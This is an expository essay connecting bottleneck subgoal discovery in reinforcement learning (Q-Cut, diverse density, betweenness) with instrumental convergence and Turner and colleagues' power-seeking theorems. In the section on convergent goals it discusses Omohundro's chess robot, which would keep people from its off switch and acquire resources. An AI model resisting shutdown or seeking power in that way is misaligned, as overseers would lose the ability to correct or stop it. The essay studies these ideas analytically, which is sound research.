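# Bottleneck subgoals and convergent instrumental goals in reinforcement learning agents

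## What are bottleneck subgoals and convergent instrumental goals?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Some methods speed up learning by giving the agent intermediate targets, or subgoals, to practise reaching. A popular choice is a bottleneck, a state that many paths between parts of the environment pass through. The standard example is a doorway between two rooms. Convergent instrumental goals come from a separate literature, much of it by people worried about what very capable AI systems might do. They are intermediate goals, such as staying in operation or gathering resources, that help with a wide range of final goals. Both ideas describe things that are useful for almost any final goal, but it is not obvious whether they describe the same things.

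### A maze with one doorway

An agent is in a maze with two side-by-side rooms, each ten cells by ten, separated by a wall with a single doorway cell. McGovern and Barto (2001) ran experiments in a maze of roughly this shape in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals*. The agent's *state* is the cell it occupies, so there are 201 possible states. At each step the agent chooses an *action* (up, down, left or right), and the environment returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. The reward is 1 for arriving at a goal cell somewhere in the right-hand room and 0 otherwise.

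In the two-room mazes used in *Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002), the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.9. The states, the actions and the probabilities of each action's outcomes make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Many textbooks also include the reward in the MDP, but keeping it separate is useful here because the goal can move while the maze stays the same.

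A *policy* is a rule that fixes, for every state, which action to take (or with what probability to take each one). To compare policies one needs a score, and the usual score is the discounted sum of rewards,

$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where γ, the *discount rate*, is a number between 0 and 1. Both maze experiments set it to 0.9. A goal that the agent reaches on its tenth step is then worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and one that it reaches on its thirtieth step is worth about 0.05. An optimal policy, one that gets the highest expected score from every state, therefore heads for the goal by the quickest route. With γ near 1 the agent is farsighted and the delay hardly matters.

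An untrained agent has no map, and its reward is 0 until it reaches the goal by chance. Under Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent keeps an estimate of the score it can expect from each action in each state. After every step, it corrects that estimate using its estimate for the state it has just entered. If all the estimates start at zero, the first successful trip changes only the estimate for the last step. The next success extends the change back by about one cell. Meanwhile, most of the agent's random moves in the left room lead to other parts of the left room. When Menache and colleagues mapped where their agents had been after 25 episodes (an episode is one trip from start to goal), the plain Q-learner had mostly explored the room it started in.

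### Options and subgoals

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, formalized the *option*, now the standard way to represent a skill the agent already has, such as getting to the doorway. An option has three parts: the set of states where it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule giving the probability that it stops in each state. A doorway option could start anywhere in the left room, follow the shortest path to the doorway and stop on arrival. The agent chooses among options just as it chooses among ordinary actions, which are options that last one step.

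The state or condition that an option aims at is its *subgoal*. The agent can't learn the option's policy from the maze's own reward, which is zero at the doorway, so the designer adds a second reward. Sutton and colleagues give the option a reward of 1 for ending at the target doorway and 0 for leaving the room any other way, while McGovern and Barto give it −1 for every step until it arrives. Both schemes make the shortest path the best one. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, stresses that this option reward is internal to the agent and distinct from the environment's reward. An agent with a doorway option therefore has a policy for reaching the doorway whether or not there is currently any reward on the other side.

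Sutton and colleagues tested how much options help in a maze of four rooms joined by hallway cells. They built eight options by hand, two per room, each leading to one of the room's exits. They began with planning, where the agent has an accurate model of the maze and computes the value of each state by repeated sweeps outward from the goal. The region of correctly valued cells grew by one cell per sweep with single-step actions, but by whole rooms with the hallway options, which covered the maze in two sweeps.

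That test favored the options because the goal was a hallway cell. The researchers therefore moved the goal to the middle of a room, which the agent could not reach using hallway options alone, and let the agent use both hallway options and single-step actions. For two sweeps, the values spread one cell at a time. Then they reached a hallway and spread room by room, and by the fourth sweep they were close to correct everywhere. With single-step actions alone, only cells within three steps of the goal would have had a value by then.

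The same options helped when the agent had to learn from experience with no model of the task. It reached either goal much sooner, even in the first episode. In that episode the agent has not yet seen any reward, so it cannot be using knowledge of where the goal is and must be exploring better. McGovern and Barto explain that an agent that picks single steps at random tends to stay inside whatever densely connected region it is in, whereas an option that leads to the doorway helps it move between the two regions and explore both more evenly.

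The same eight options worked for both goals without modification. A new task in the same maze moves the reward but not the doors, so an agent that has already learned to reach a door can reuse that skill.

Options never improve the best long-run performance an agent can reach, since an agent with single-step actions can eventually do just as well. They can reduce it, as happened when the agent that had only hallway options was given a goal in the middle of a room. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that adding options can slow planning down, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding a good set may take more experience and computation than solving the task outright. Finding options makes most sense for an agent that will face many tasks.

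Sutton and colleagues left open where subgoals should come from, and bottlenecks were one answer. McGovern and Barto look for regions that the agent tends to visit on successful trips but not on unsuccessful ones. Menache and colleagues look for the borders between densely connected areas, states "where many paths coincide". Their algorithm, Q-Cut, finds these states from the agent's own record of moves, and their agent improved noticeably within two or three episodes of learning. The test mazes were very small, though, and McGovern and Barto concede that some tasks have no sensible bottlenecks. They also give a non-spatial example, a game in which the useful subgoal is having a key, because the agent must find it before it can open a door and go on.

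### Goals that serve many goals

A bottleneck subgoal such as having the key is similar to a convergent instrumental goal. An agent pursues a *final* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal because it helps with something else. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain instrumental tendencies. He called them drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He listed drives to model and improve oneself, to make one's goals explicit and act rationally on them, to protect those goals from alteration, to avoid harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

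Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Nobody has given it a goal of surviving, but it can't play chess if someone switches it off. If it can reason about the off switch, it therefore has a reason to keep people away from the switch. It also has a reason to acquire resources, because space, time, free energy and matter are useful for nearly any goal, including chess. Omohundro allows exceptions, mostly to agents' tendency to protect their goals. For instance, an agent might deter a rival by adding a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, to its goals and letting the rival see the change.

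The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, in 2012. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) quotes him as saying that an instrumental value is convergent if attaining it would make the agent's goal more likely to be achieved "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom's list overlaps heavily with Omohundro's: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

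The thesis covers "a wide range" of goals, but not all of them. For example, an agent whose final goal is to be off has no reason to guard its off switch. How wide the range is depends on which goals one thinks an agent might have and how likely each of them is. This assumption is called the *goal distribution*, and verbal statements of the thesis tend to leave it vague.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador reject this conclusion, arguing that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. This seems right about instincts, but the chess robot does not need one to resist being switched off. Turner and colleagues similarly reply that convergent instrumental goals come from the structure of MDPs, not from a habit of seeing human motives in machines. The layout of states and actions can make one choice useful under most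 reward functions and another useful under few. They focus on power, which they define as "the ability to achieve goals in general". Money gives an agent power, and a deactivated agent has none.

### Where the two ideas meet

By this standard, the doorway looks like a small example of a convergent instrumental goal. If the agent starts in the left room and its goal is drawn at random from the other 200 cells, it has to reach the doorway for 101 of them (the right-hand room plus the doorway itself). For the other 99, going to the doorway is at best a detour. In the two-room experiments, the goal is always in the right-hand room, so an agent starting in the left room always needs the doorway.

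Turner and colleagues connect bottleneck states to convergent instrumental goals. In a 2020 draft, they use "robustly instrumental" for what others call convergently instrumental. They say researchers had already recognised such states as important to learning, and cite the Q-Cut work as an example. In the published version, they go a little further and describe Menache and colleagues as navigating towards "convergently instrumental bottleneck states".

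This passing remark in a survey of related work comes without an argument and conflates two kinds of usefulness. Menache and colleagues aim their agent at bottlenecks to speed up learning. An agent that already had the optimal policy for its task would still walk through the doorway, but it would gain nothing from having a doorway option. Instrumental convergence concerns what helps an agent achieve a goal, whether or not it is fully trained. A state could be an excellent practice target without helping the agent much to achieve its goal.

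A state can also help an agent in more than one way. It can be a bottleneck, which the agent passes through on the way to many places, or it can be powerful, meaning that the agent can do much from there. The doorway is a bottleneck almost by definition, and the agent leaves it behind after using it, but the agent still has the key in McGovern and Barto's game afterwards. Survival, the most famous item on both lists, is hardly a place on a route, since in an MDP it amounts to staying out of a state that has no exits.

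Turner and colleagues use a thought experiment to illustrate what it means to be well placed. An agent receives a series of tasks from a known distribution, with enough idle time between them to reach any state. It should wait in the state from which the highest achievable score, averaged over the possible next tasks, is greatest. Their formal measure, POWER, is a normalised version of this average. Empowerment, an older measure, instead measures how much an agent's choices can determine about its future state. Neither calculation counts the paths that cross a state. That count matters for an agent that already knows where it is going, which the waiting agent does not.

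Both kinds of state could count as convergent instrumental goals under Bostrom's definition, since reaching either can improve an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals. In the two-room maze, a single cell may well be both. If the doorway is stretched into a long corridor, every trip between the rooms still passes through the middle of it, but an agent there can move in only two directions and is far from either room. The centre of a large open hall is close to many other places, but any path can go around it. It is at this point an open question whether the states that bottleneck methods identify are generally also the powerful ones.

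## How do agents find bottlenecks, and whose paths do they count?

A learning agent in the two-room maze has only a record of the cells it has visited and the moves it has made between them, so it needs a rule for identifying the doorway from that record. Bacon (2013), in *On the Bottleneck Concept for Options Discovery*, divides such rules into those that rely on how often the agent visits each state and those that partition a graph of states and moves. He adds that some people regarded the bottleneck idea as "merely a trick" because it had little theory behind it. For a comparison with convergent instrumental goals, whose paths a rule counts matters more than which kind of rule it is, because a rule that counts only paths to one goal can pick a state that is useless for every other goal.

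### States on successful trips

The crudest way to find a bottleneck is to count how often the agent visits each location. When McGovern and Barto tried this in a two-room maze, the raw totals were little help, since an agent spends most of its time inside the rooms and very little in the doorway. Counting each cell at most once per trip worked better, because every successful trip has to use the doorway, while different trips pass through different cells elsewhere. These counts were still noisy and did not use information from failed trips.

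McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, proposed finding bottlenecks with a measure that uses both successful and unsuccessful trips. The measure comes from a type of learning problem in which the learner gets labelled "bags" of items instead of labelled items. A positive bag contains at least one example of the target, and a negative bag contains none. Here each bag is a trip, the items are the states the agent passed through, and the target is the bottleneck. The designer decides what makes a trip successful, for instance reaching the goal within a certain number of steps.

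For a candidate state c, the *diverse density* is, up to a constant,

$$DD(c) = \prod_{i}\Big[1-\prod_{j}(1-p_{ij})\Big]\;\prod_{k}\prod_{j}(1-q_{kj})$$

where p_ij is the probability that the j-th state on the i-th successful trip matches c, and q_kj is the same thing for the k-th unsuccessful trip. The probability of a match falls off along a bell curve with distance from c. If the curve is so narrow that a state matches only itself, the formula becomes very simple: DD(c) is 1 if every successful trip visits c and no unsuccessful trip does, and 0 otherwise. A wider curve gives some credit for near misses.

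The goal is on every successful trip too, and so is the starting state if the agent always starts in the same place. Both would rank at least as high as the doorway. The formula by itself can't distinguish the goal from a state on the way to it, so McGovern and Barto exclude the states around the start and the goal from the bags, using a filter that the designer sets by hand for each task.

Unsuccessful trips cause a different problem. If the agent wanders through the doorway and then fails to find the goal in time, that one trip can ruin the doorway's score. McGovern and Barto acknowledge this, and they avoided it in the two-room experiment by using no negative bags. They counted every trip that reached the goal as positive, however long it took, so the measure they tested was closer to "on all the successful trips" than to the full definition. This measure put most of the subgoals near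 the doorway over 30 runs.

They then moved the goal from the lower right corner to the upper right corner and made the agent's moves less reliable. An agent that kept its doorway option from the first task learned the second task much faster than one with only single-step actions. An agent that kept its value estimates from the first task did much worse than either, presumably because those estimates led it towards the old goal. This is good evidence that a doorway skill can remain useful when the goal changes. But both goals were in the right-hand room and the agent always started in the left-hand one, so the experiment didn't test a goal for which the doorway was useless.

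### Cutting the transition graph

Diverse density requires successful trips, which the agent has to make without help from the options it is trying to discover. Menache and colleagues wanted to find bottlenecks sooner, so they designed Q-Cut to use every move the agent has made, whether or not the trip succeeded.

The agent first turns its history into a graph. Each state it has visited becomes a node, and each move it has observed from state i to state j becomes an arc. Each arc needs a capacity, like a pipe. Menache and colleagues settled on the relative frequency n(i→j)/n(i), the number of moves from i to j divided by the number of visits to i, which worked best in their experiments. Using the raw number of moves instead gives large capacities to the region around the start, where an untrained agent spends its time moving at random. Giving every arc a capacity of 1 ignores how likely the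 moves are.

The agent then chooses a source s and a target t, and looks for the *minimum cut*, the set of arcs with the smallest total capacity whose removal would cut s off from t. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the capacity of this cut equals the largest possible flow from s to t. Standard algorithms find the cut in time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. In the two-room maze, an agent moving at random would give each arc a capacity of about 0.25. If s is in the left room and t is in a corner of the right room, cutting the single arc into the doorway removes a capacity of 0.25, while isolating the corner requires cutting two arcs with a total capacity of 0.5.

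Some minimum cuts are useless, so the agent accepts a cut only if its *quality factor* is above a threshold:

$$Q[N_s,N_t]=\frac{|N_s|\,|N_t|}{A(N_s,N_t)}$$

Here |N_s| and |N_t| are the numbers of states on the source's side and the target's side, and A(N_s, N_t) is the number of arcs between them. If we count arcs in one direction, cutting at the doorway gives 100 × 101 / 1 = 10,100. Cutting the left room down the middle gives 50 × 151 / 10 = 755, and cutting off one corner cell gives 1 × 200 / 2 = 100. The value is high when few arcs connect two large areas.

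The agent treats the state at the far end of each arc in an accepted cut as a bottleneck. It then replays its recorded moves, with an artificial positive reward at the bottleneck, to train an option for reaching that state from anywhere on the source's side of the cut.

Menache and colleagues tested Q-Cut in two mazes, one with a single passage between the rooms and one with two. The agent started each episode at a random place in the left room, and every 1,000 steps it computed a cut between a random state in that room and the goal in the other. Its performance improved within 2 to 3 episodes, on average over 50 runs, and was close to optimal within 20 to 30. They say McGovern and Barto's frequency-based method needs about 25 episodes to improve significantly in the one-passage maze. Much of that difference is probably waiting time, since McGovern and Barto's agent did not get its options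 until about trial 20 in their own two-room runs, while a minimum cut can identify a passage that the agent has used only a few times.

After 25 episodes, the bottlenecks were the most visited states in both mazes, so the agent evidently used its new options. But it had good reason to use them because the goal was always on the other side of the bottleneck. We can't infer from the visits whether an agent with a different goal would have done the same.

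Each cut separates one source from one target, but these need not be the start and the goal. Menache and colleagues call the choice "task dependent" and allow any two states that are far apart. They also describe a version that splits the maze at each bottleneck it finds, then looks for more within each piece. In a six-room maze, this version found its first bottleneck halfway through the first episode on average, before the agent knew where the goal was.

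*Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2005) presents L-Cut, an algorithm that doesn't need the source and target. L-Cut takes a short stretch of recent experience and splits its states into two groups so that the agent seldom moves between them. States that repeatedly end up on the border become subgoals. In each of 50 trials in a two-room maze, L-Cut found exactly one subgoal, which was the doorway in 34 trials and a cell next to it in the other 16.

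Şimşek and colleagues argue that such states are useful for other tasks because their definition does not mention the reward function. They say that getting to the doorway helps the agent whatever it needs to do in the other room. Klissarov and colleagues similarly call bottlenecks "largely task-agnostic". The doorway stays in the same place when the reward moves, but it is not useful for every reward, because the agent might have nothing to do in the other room. Finding out how often that happens requires counting goals as well as the borders between regions.

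### Facts that every plan needs

Classical planning uses a stricter notion of a bottleneck. In classical planning, a program gets a full description of a task and searches for a sequence of actions that solves it. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011; first appeared in 2004) defines a *landmark* as a fact that is true at some point in every plan that solves a given task. A state here is a set of facts, such as "block C has nothing on top of it", and each action has preconditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes.

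In one example, block D starts on top of block C, and the goal is to have C on A and B on D. Every plan has to clear C before moving it, so "C is clear" is a landmark, even though it is not part of the goal. The planner should also clear C early, because if it first stacks B on D, it achieves half the goal but then has to take B off again to reach C.

Under this definition, all the initial facts and all the goal facts are landmarks, for the same reason that the start and the goal score highly on diverse density. Hoffmann and colleagues call these landmarks trivial. Finding the others is hard because deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard in general as deciding whether a task has any solution. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore use approximations to find landmarks, then give them to an existing planner as a series of smaller tasks. In eight test domains,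 this consistently sped up two versions of the planner FF, and it sped up another planner, LPG, in about half the domains. The plans were usually slightly longer.

The only doorway between two rooms is a landmark when the agent starts in one room and has a goal in the other. If there is a second doorway, neither is a landmark, because a plan can use the other one. Q-Cut would still select both. *The LAMA Planner* (2014), which describes a later planning system, mentions disjunctive landmarks, which are sets of facts where every plan needs at least one. Here, the set is the two doorways.

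Suppose that the maze has one doorway again, but that both the start and the goal are in the left room. The doorway is not a landmark, because the agent can walk straight to the goal. It scores low on diverse density, because few successful trips go near it. Q-Cut cannot return it when s is the start and t is the goal, because a cut at the doorway would leave both on the same side. These results depend on where the goal is, as well as on the maze, because all three measures count paths to one goal (or, in Q-Cut's case, to one chosen target). That is appropriate if the agent has one task to learn, but it leaves out most of what makes an instrumental goal convergent.

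### Counting over all pairs

Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, make the same complaint about diverse density. It compares different paths to the same destination, so it misses any bottleneck that is not on the way there. They wanted subgoals that help an agent get efficiently from many starting points to many destinations, and they took a measure from social network analysis that counts exactly this. The *betweenness* of a state v is

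$$b(v)=\sum_{s\neq t\neq v}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\,w_{st}$$

where σ_st is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w_st is a weight for the pair. If all the shortest paths from s to t go through v, the pair contributes its full weight. If a third of them do, it contributes a third.

With every weight set to 1, the doorway of the two-room maze scores 20,000. Every path between the 100 cells on the left and the 100 cells on the right uses it, and there are 10,000 such pairs in each direction. Pairs within a room add nothing, so the doorway lies on the paths connecting about half of the 39,800 ordered pairs of other cells.

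The two cells beside the doorway, however, score slightly higher than the doorway itself. The cell to the left of the doorway lies between the 99 other cells in its room and the 101 cells beyond it, which makes 19,998 pairs, counting both directions. It is also on some shortest paths within the left room. If the doorway is near the middle of the wall, there are four cells above this one along the wall and five below, and the straight paths between the two groups add another 40. Şimşek and Barto found the same pattern in their own two-room maze. They define subgoals as *local maxima*, states with a higher betweenness than their immediate neighbours, so their subgoals were the two cells beside the doorway. The difference hardly matters for training an agent, but it means that the highest-scoring state need not be the narrowest point of the maze, even in the standard example.

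To test the skills, Şimşek and Barto gave an agent 100 tasks in the same maze, each with a randomly chosen start and goal. This tests usefulness across goals better than moving the goal within one room. The agent with betweenness skills needed far fewer total steps than an agent with only single-step actions. An agent with the same number of skills aimed at random states improved much less, so the choice of subgoals mattered.

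Betweenness can also find bottlenecks that aren't created by walls. In one of Şimşek and Barto's open grids, the penalty for crossing a dark square is 100 times that for crossing a light one. The routes with the lowest total penalty pass through certain light squares, which then act like doorways. Betweenness finds these squares because each edge in the graph is weighted by its penalty. Methods that partition a graph by its connections miss them because the grid has no weakly connected regions. Şimşek and Barto say a doorway is useful because it lies between many sources and destinations, which graph partitioning captures only indirectly.

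Q-Cut's quality factor is an example of the indirect route. Menache and colleagues justify the product |N_s||N_t| as a way of favouring large, balanced areas. It is also the number of ways to choose a start on one side of the cut and a goal on the other. If the two sides meet at a single doorway, a cut with a high quality factor therefore marks a state with high betweenness. However, the algorithm uses the quality factor only to accept or reject a cut it has already chosen for one source and one target.

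Changing the data can also bring the results closer to betweenness. Some researchers collected trips from many tasks with different starts and goals and looked for states the trips had in common. Şimşek and Barto say that subgoals found this way become more like theirs as the number of tasks grows. However, the agent must first learn the best policy for each task.

### The weights as a goal distribution

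Setting every weight to 1 treats each start and each destination as equally important, which is an assumption about the agent's future goals. Şimşek and Barto allow the weights to depend on the reward function, or on a probability distribution over reward functions. Klissarov and colleagues describe the weight more narrowly, as the expected reward on the way from s to t.

For an agent that starts in a known state s₀ and will get a goal t with probability p(t), a natural choice is w_st = p(t) when s = s₀, and 0 for every other start. The sum then becomes

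$$b(v)=\sum_{t\neq v}p(t)\,\frac{\sigma_{s_0t}(v)}{\sigma_{s_0t}}$$

The case t = s₀ is left out because the agent is already there. The pair weights now form a probability distribution over goals, so if the agent's moves always succeed and it chooses at random among equally short paths, the result is the probability that it will pass through v on its way to a different goal.

How useful the doorway is in the two-room maze depends on where the goals are as well as on the layout. With a start on the left and all 200 goals equally likely, the doorway's probability is 100/200. The count is one lower than the earlier 101 because a journey that ends at the doorway is excluded. The probability rises to 1 if all the goals are on the right, beyond the doorway, and falls to 0 if they are all on the left.

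Şimşek and Barto (2007), in *Betweenness Centrality as a Basis for Forming Skills*, had already counted paths from one start at a time. They reasoned that an agent choosing a skill is always at a particular place in the network, whereas a social scientist cares about the network as a whole. They also suggested weighting destinations by the agent's estimate of where rewards are likely to be. In a four-room maze, the subgoals with the most support were the eight cells around the four doorways. But the method also produced skills that took the agent out of a corner towards the middle of the room. The middle lies on many of the shortest paths from a corner to other places, so it qualifies under this measure, even though paths can go around it and it isn't a bottleneck in the strict sense.

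In Tic-Tac-Toe, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that end in a win for the agent and 0 to all others. With equal weights, paths to a loss would have counted as much as paths to a win. Apart from some trivial positions in which the agent could win at once, the local maxima of betweenness were ten positions from which it could set up a fork, a double threat that the opponent cannot block. These subgoals all serve the single goal of winning, though the agent can win in many ways. Betweenness can therefore be as narrow as the other measures, and it measures usefulness across a wide range of goals only if the weights cover a wide range of goals.

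Of the four measures, only betweenness counts across goals directly, but other definitions do so too. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* considers a family of tasks with the same transition graph and different goals, and measures how much an agent needs to know about its current goal to choose its next action. Subgoals are the states where the agent needs new information about the goal. In the two-room maze, an agent in the left room needs to know only that its goal is on the right, because the same moves to the doorway are correct for all 100 cells on that side. It needs the exact location only after it has gone through. I think this explains particularly clearly why a doorway resembles a convergent instrumental goal, since agents with different goals should do the same thing for a while.

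All of this assumes that the agent has the graph, because computing betweenness exactly takes the complete set of states and moves. Şimşek and Barto offer it mainly as a definition of what less demanding methods should look for. Their own such method builds many small graphs from stretches of 1,000 moves and keeps the states that are often local maxima of betweenness. Klissarov and colleagues note that most bottleneck methods struggle in large or continuous environments, where no one can write the graph down. Adding agents also made detection harder in a test reported in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025). A method that built local graphs during training identified a bottleneck very well with one agent, much less confidently with two, and not at all with three or more.

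### Skills that stay inside a room

*Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning* (Evans and Şimşek, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that the local maxima of betweenness are all the subgoals an agent with many possible goals would need, even if betweenness measures usefulness across goals. Evans and Şimşek use a score called *modularity* to divide the transition graph into clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. Their algorithm starts with every state in its own cluster and moves states between neighbouring clusters as long as the score rises. It then treats each cluster as a single node and repeats the process, producing larger and larger clusters. Each skill takes the agent from one cluster to a neighbouring one, and the skills at each level are built from those on the level below.

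Many of these skills pass through betweenness maxima, including those for moving between rooms in the four-room maze and, in a small taxi simulation, those for picking up the passenger and crossing between the two halves of the grid. The overlap is complete in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three poles. The highest maxima separate the largest clusters, and the player crosses between these clusters by moving the largest disc. The second-highest maxima separate the clusters one level down.

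No betweenness maxima correspond to the skills for moving around within a single room. Evans and Şimşek consider the hierarchy a more important difference, because it is unclear how to arrange betweenness subgoals into several levels. This is unclear even in the Towers of Hanoi, where the larger and smaller maxima seem to suggest different levels.

Their agent learned substantially faster than one with betweenness skills in five of six environments. The exception was the Towers of Hanoi, where no set of skills helped much. The within-room skills don't explain all of the improvement, because an agent with the same skills in a flat arrangement learned more slowly than one with the hierarchy. But a skill that takes an agent most of the way to the far corner of its own room is obviously useful when its goal is there, since it doesn't need to go through the doorway.

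## What do the power-seeking theorems say about bottlenecks?

Betweenness with a single starting state and a weight for each goal gives the chance that an agent will pass through a state on its way to a random goal. Turner and colleagues use a similar probability, but their goals are reward functions instead of destinations. They compare this probability with POWER, their measure of how well placed an agent is. Their theorems give conditions under which the choice that leads to more POWER is also optimal for more goals. In the 2020 draft of their paper, one condition is that a particular state is a "bottleneck". The version published at NeurIPS in 2021 keeps a similar condition but doesn't use the word in its main results.

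### Visit distributions, optimality probability and POWER

A small one-way maze illustrates the definitions. An agent starts at a junction between two passages, each one cell long. The left passage leads to dead end A, and the right passage leads to either dead end B or C, whichever the agent chooses. The agent can't turn back, and it stays permanently in the dead end it reaches.

A *visit distribution* records how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. For a policy π that starts in state s, it is

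$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\big]$$

where s_t is the agent's state after t steps and **e** is a list with a 1 for that state and a 0 for every other. If γ is 0.9, turning left gives 1 for the junction, 0.9 for the left passage and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 for A. The entries always add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here, so choosing a policy amounts to dividing a fixed budget of time among the states.

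A policy's score is found by multiplying its visit distribution by the reward in each state and adding the results. Turning left is worth the junction's reward, plus 0.9 times the passage's, plus 8.1 times A's. The set of all visit distributions available from s, written F(s), is therefore a complete list of the agent's options there. The junction has three options and a dead end has one. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution *dominated* if it is never the only best choice, whatever the rewards. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two neighbouring states, alternating between them is dominated because staying in the better one does at least as well.

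The *optimality probability* of an action a in state s is

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal D}(s,a,\gamma)=\mathbb{P}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big(\exists\,\pi^*\in\Pi^*(R,\gamma):\ \pi^*(s)=a\big)$$

where 𝒟 is the goal distribution, R is a reward function drawn from it, and Π*(R, γ) is the set of optimal policies for R. In words, it is the probability that some optimal policy takes that action. Suppose that each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution and that γ is very close to 1, so that only the dead ends matter. Each dead end then has a 1/3 chance of being the best, and turning right has an optimality probability of 2/3.

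The same definition applies to any set of visit distributions, such as those that include the doorway of the two-room maze. If the agent starts in the left room and is rewarded only for staying on one of the other 200 cells, chosen at random, the optimality probability of visiting the doorway is 101/200, as counted earlier. This probability is the same as weighted betweenness from a single start, except in how the two measures treat ties and journeys that end at the doorway.

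POWER measures something else:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the best score the agent can get from s under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next. The total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor in front converts it to a reward per step.

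If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected value of the best of n draws is n/(n+1). In the one-way maze, a dead end and the left passage each have a POWER of 1/2, since the agent has no choice in either. The right passage has a POWER of 2/3. The junction's POWER approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1, because a farsighted agent there can still pick the best of all three dead ends. No state can have more POWER than the expected highest reward in the whole environment. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there.

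These values depend on the goal distribution. If the agent's only possible goal is to be in A, A has as much POWER as any state can have. To show that the right passage generally has more POWER, Turner and colleagues need an argument that covers many goal distributions.

### Swapping the rewards

Suppose the three dead ends have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, every other cell has 0, and the agent is farsighted. Turning left is optimal in two of the six possible arrangements, those with the 3 in A, and turning right is optimal in the other four.

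Turner and colleagues prove the general result without listing arrangements. They exchange the rewards of the left and right passages, and those of A and B. The agent can then earn by turning right whatever it could have earned by turning left, at the same times. So if left was strictly better before the exchange, right is strictly better afterwards. Repeating the exchange restores the original rewards, so two different arrangements never turn into the same one. There are therefore at least as many arrangements that favour right as arrangements that favour left. This holds for any set of rewards and any discount rate.

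The right-hand options contain a "copy" of the left-hand options, in the sense that relabelling some states turns every visit distribution on the left into one on the right. The right-hand side is favored because it also has dead end C, which has no counterpart on the left.

The argument extends from single reward functions to goal distributions. Permuting the states in every possible way assigns a goal distribution's rewards to different states, producing a collection of distributions that Turner and colleagues call an *orbit*. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) therefore calls their framework the "Orbital Markov Model". One quantity is at least as large as another "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions make it strictly larger as make it strictly smaller. The theorems depend on giving every permutation equal weight, but it is disputed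 whether all permutations deserve it.

A state s has at least as much POWER as a state s′ for most goal distributions if the options at s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at s′ (Proposition 6.6 of the published paper). The right passage therefore has at least as much POWER as the left one for most goal distributions.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s, where the options that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′. It has two conclusions, each with its own extra condition:

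- Action a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ for most goal distributions, provided that the agent can't get back to s after taking a′.
- Action a is optimal at least as often as a′ for most goal distributions, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) at s.

Turning right at the junction satisfies both conditions.

A copy has to match step for step, which limits the possible comparisons. If the right passage were two cells long, the agent would reach B and C a step later than it could reach A. No relabelling could remove that delay, so Proposition 6.9 would not show which way an impatient agent tends to go. Gaps of this kind may be unavoidable. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default* (2025) studies agents in finite decision trees, with utilities assigned to final outcomes, and proves that neither power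 nor any other convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face.

An action can be the most likely choice without being optimal for most goals. In an example from the 2020 draft, a farsighted agent is more likely to go right than to take any other action, but the probability that going right is optimal is only 2/5.

### The bottleneck as a fork

Definition 6.3 of the 2020 draft introduces a *state-space bottleneck*. Starting from s, state s′ is a bottleneck for a set of states via action a if the agent can reach those states, but only by taking a (or an equivalent action) at s′. This is stricter than requiring s′ to lie on many paths. It is closer to a landmark in classical planning, since every route to the set must pass through s′, but it also restricts which action the agent takes there.

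Theorem 6.6 of the draft is about two actions, a and a′, at s′. It assumes that s′ is a bottleneck via a for every state the agent could reach after a, and via a′ for every state it could reach after a′. If the options that use a contain a copy of those that use a′, then a is optimal at least as often as a′ and leads to at least as much POWER. The draft's proof assumes that rewards are independent and identically distributed across states. The published version replaces this assumption with the count over orbits.

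The bottleneck assumption makes the swap work. Suppose the one-way maze had a fast tunnel to B that began before the junction. If a reward function makes A the best place to be, the agent turns left. Swapping the rewards of A and B makes B the best place, but the agent would now take the tunnel and never reach the junction. The swap would no longer turn a reward function that favors left into one that favors right. Without the tunnel, options that avoid both branches never visit the swapped cells, so the swap doesn't change their values.

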